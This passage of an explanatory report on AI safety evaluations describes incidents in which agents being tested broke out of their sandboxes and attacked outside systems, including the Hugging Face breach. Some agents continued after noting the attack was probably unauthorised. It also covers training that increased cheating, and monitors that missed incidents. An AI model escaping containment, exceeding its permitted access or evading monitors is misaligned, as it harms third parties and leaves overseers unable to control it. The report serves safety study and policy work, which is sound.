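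Anthropic now blames biased reasoning and recklessness, along with the open connection. Some of OpenAI's agents similarly wrote that the attack was probably unauthorised and continued anyway, while others refused to take part.

Training may be one source of this behaviour. OpenAI found that attempts to cheat by probing the surrounding computer systems became more common during a training run that contributed to its research model. Anthropic tested the idea by training a model on 80 sets of tasks that it could solve by cheating. In simulated tests, this model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack outside systems. It had misbehaved less before the extra training.

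A more worrying explanation is that the risk grows with the ability being tested. A model that can find unknown flaws in a target can also find them in its own sandbox, and OpenAI's models did. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's summary of the brief that Tucker and colleagues criticise, leaves open whether today's safeguards will work once agents can understand and plan around them.

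Anthropic's incidents give this explanation little support, because the models used an open connection and basic attack methods. More capable models might even be safer if they are better at recognising real targets. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But the newer models took such actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so the result is weak evidence of how they would treat a real target. The research model that stopped its attack may have done so by chance, since it continued in most replays.

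The explanations are compatible, since weak engineering let the models reach other people's systems and poor alignment helps explain why they attacked those systems. A properly sealed environment would have prevented Anthropic's incidents, as the company itself says. OpenAI's case is harder, because only days earlier the company had blocked the routes it knew about. Relying on any one barrier becomes less safe as models become more capable.

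### A second barrier around the test

One response is to separate the safeguards that a test needs to relax from those that protect everyone else. *Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) proposes an inner sandbox where testers may relax selected safeguards and an outer boundary whose controls always stay on. Qinghua Lu works at the Australian research agency CSIRO and is a member of the UN panel.

Suppose a model escapes from the inner sandbox but remains inside the outer boundary. The testers may want to see whether it finds another way out or recruits another agent. The outer boundary lets them keep watching, but if they had only one barrier, they would have to stop at once. Lu would stop the run if the activity could affect real people or systems, exceeded agreed limits, or became too hard to monitor.

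An outer boundary does not have to be more sophisticated than the model. Lu points out that checking a safety condition can be easier than solving the model's task. For example, a rule that blocks all internet traffic works without any understanding of the attack. This reasoning is weaker for a barrier with an opening. OpenAI's sandbox had to let software packages in, and the models got out through the service that supplied them.

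Lu's other proposals cost mainly time and computing:

- Several supervisors, human or AI, can judge a doubtful action by different methods. This slows decisions, and they may all overlook the same danger.
- A separate program can check that safety controls really work, which takes extra tests and sometimes human review.
- Monitors can record a run without giving the model any feedback. Detailed records take more storage and more people to read them.
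- A coordinated shutdown can stop every program and delegated task that an agent has started. If the records are incomplete, it may interrupt unrelated tests too.

Shutdown can't necessarily undo an effect outside the boundary, such as a change to another company's system, so it cannot replace containment.

### Deciding when to stop

When staff can't interpret a severe alert, OpenAI now requires them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, responders could let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it. The new rule would have required them to pause it, because the alert was plainly not false.

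The rule need not interrupt much work. If staff can dismiss most false alarms within half an hour, those alarms take up only staff time, and a test stops unnecessarily only when a false alarm is hard to recognise.

Thirty minutes is fast enough for some attacks but slow for others. OpenAI's agents took just under 13 hours to go from running commands on one Hugging Face server to controlling several groups of machines, while the Mythos 5 package reached 15 systems in about an hour. OpenAI eventually wants its monitoring system to shut down severe cases automatically.

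Anthropic has already built a classifier for its internal evaluations that blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person when a model aggressively probes its test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. This is safer than waiting for someone to respond, but testers do not learn whether the attempt would have worked. Lu's approach would preserve more of that information, provided the outer boundary is reliable.

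### Pauses and hardening at the companies

OpenAI disabled ExploitGym and stopped all use of the research model. It also paused a late stage of training for its newest models, and in late August its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold. The company reported significant costs and delays to its research. It now monitors the written reasoning of every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever the model uses tools in training or evaluation. This monitoring takes much more computing power.

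Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and, more briefly, its own cyber evaluations. It also suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. The pauses gave it time to improve its sandboxes and monitoring, but pausing outside testing also temporarily removed an important check on what a developer reports about its own model.

### New conditions for outside testers

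Testers have been able to resume work for Anthropic if they accept certain conditions. By default, a cyber evaluation must have no internet access. Anthropic may agree to exceptions if it and the tester can reliably detect and stop a model that goes beyond its task. A test like AISI's in July would need such an exception. The conditions make accidents less likely, but they also give a developer more influence over how outsiders test its models.

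Every prompt must also state what the model may and may not do. Anthropic wants testers to write "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access", because a false statement about the environment may lead a model to conclude that real systems are simulated. Such instructions are easy to add, but their effect can fade. When investigators reminded Mythos 5 of its limits during replays, it stopped immediately in 90% of cases if the reminder was the latest thing it had read. If three of the model's own turns followed the reminder, it stopped in only 40%.

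Testers must also confirm that each task has a solution. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed while coordinating the Hugging Face attack. Dropping them all would have removed much of the pressure to cheat, but also 22% of the test, including tasks on which a first success would reveal a new ability. Testers can keep the hard tasks if an expert first shows that they are solvable, though this may take experts a lot of time.

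Before the evaluation starts, the model itself must look for weaknesses in the sandbox and try to escape. It does this without internet access and under close human supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox. Testers must monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic throughout the real test. A large company can probably meet these conditions more easily than a small research group, so requiring them could reduce the number of independent testers.

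### Guidance from governments

In October 2026, the standards agency NIST and the security agencies NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for American developers and evaluators. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the US government's preferred term for AI. Hale notes in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (2026) that the document is aimed especially at unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards.

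The agencies define a control incident as an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls, whether or not anyone outside is affected. By this definition, the activity that OpenAI's responders found on 27 June was already an incident. The agencies also ask companies to plan for near-misses, in which an incident was likely but did not happen.

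They advise developers to give agents only the access they need, and to assume that agents will often find mistakes in a system's settings. Developers should also decide in advance how to respond to particular situations, and test their controls before relying on them. These steps take time, and strict limits on access make a test less like a real attack.

Johnson also highlights recommendations that executives be personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, and that developers invite independent auditors to examine their controls. Involving executives is likely to make both pausing and restarting slower. Some critics think OpenAI and Anthropic rely too heavily on small organisations such as METR and Redwood Research, and want established security firms to do more of the auditing.

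The agencies also warn against relying only on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. Anthropic's experience supports the warning, because one of its new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. But people can't read every transcript themselves. In Anthropic's wider search, an automatic scan selected 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review more closely. A person who spent one minute on each would need about 77 working years.

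Australia responded sooner, on 24 July, three days after OpenAI's disclosure. Its signals intelligence and cyber security agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), issued a notice about the opportunities and risks of capable agents. Lu also lists ASD guidance on securing AI testing environments. As with the American practices, each extra layer of security takes time to set up and check before a test can begin.

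In their September brief, the UN panel's 40 experts consider overlooked security practices the most immediate lesson, but they are more concerned that current training can lead agents to adopt their own goals and hide what they do. They point to incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layers of safeguards in aviation and medicine, but doubt that these will be enough as agents improve. Independent scrutiny can also delay a test, and detailed reports may expose weaknesses that a developer has not yet fixed.

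### Reporting and liability

Two members of the US Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The bill would require large developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models if the government ordered it. Developers would also have to report certain serious events, but only those that happen outside structured testing.

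The bill's sponsors cite the Hugging Face breach as an example of the danger, but the reporting duty would probably not have covered it, because the breach happened during a test and the bill exempts such incidents. The exemption has a sensible purpose, since testers deliberately provoke dangerous behaviour, and having to report all of it would take up their time and might discourage difficult tests. A rule that exempted only effects contained within the test environment would avoid most of that burden and still cover the breach.

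Tucker and colleagues would put more weight on corporate liability, which they consider tried and tested. If developers have to pay for the damage their tests do to others, they have a stronger reason to spend on containment. But the threat of lawsuits could also lead developers to run fewer realistic tests, give outside testers less access, or publish less about what went wrong.
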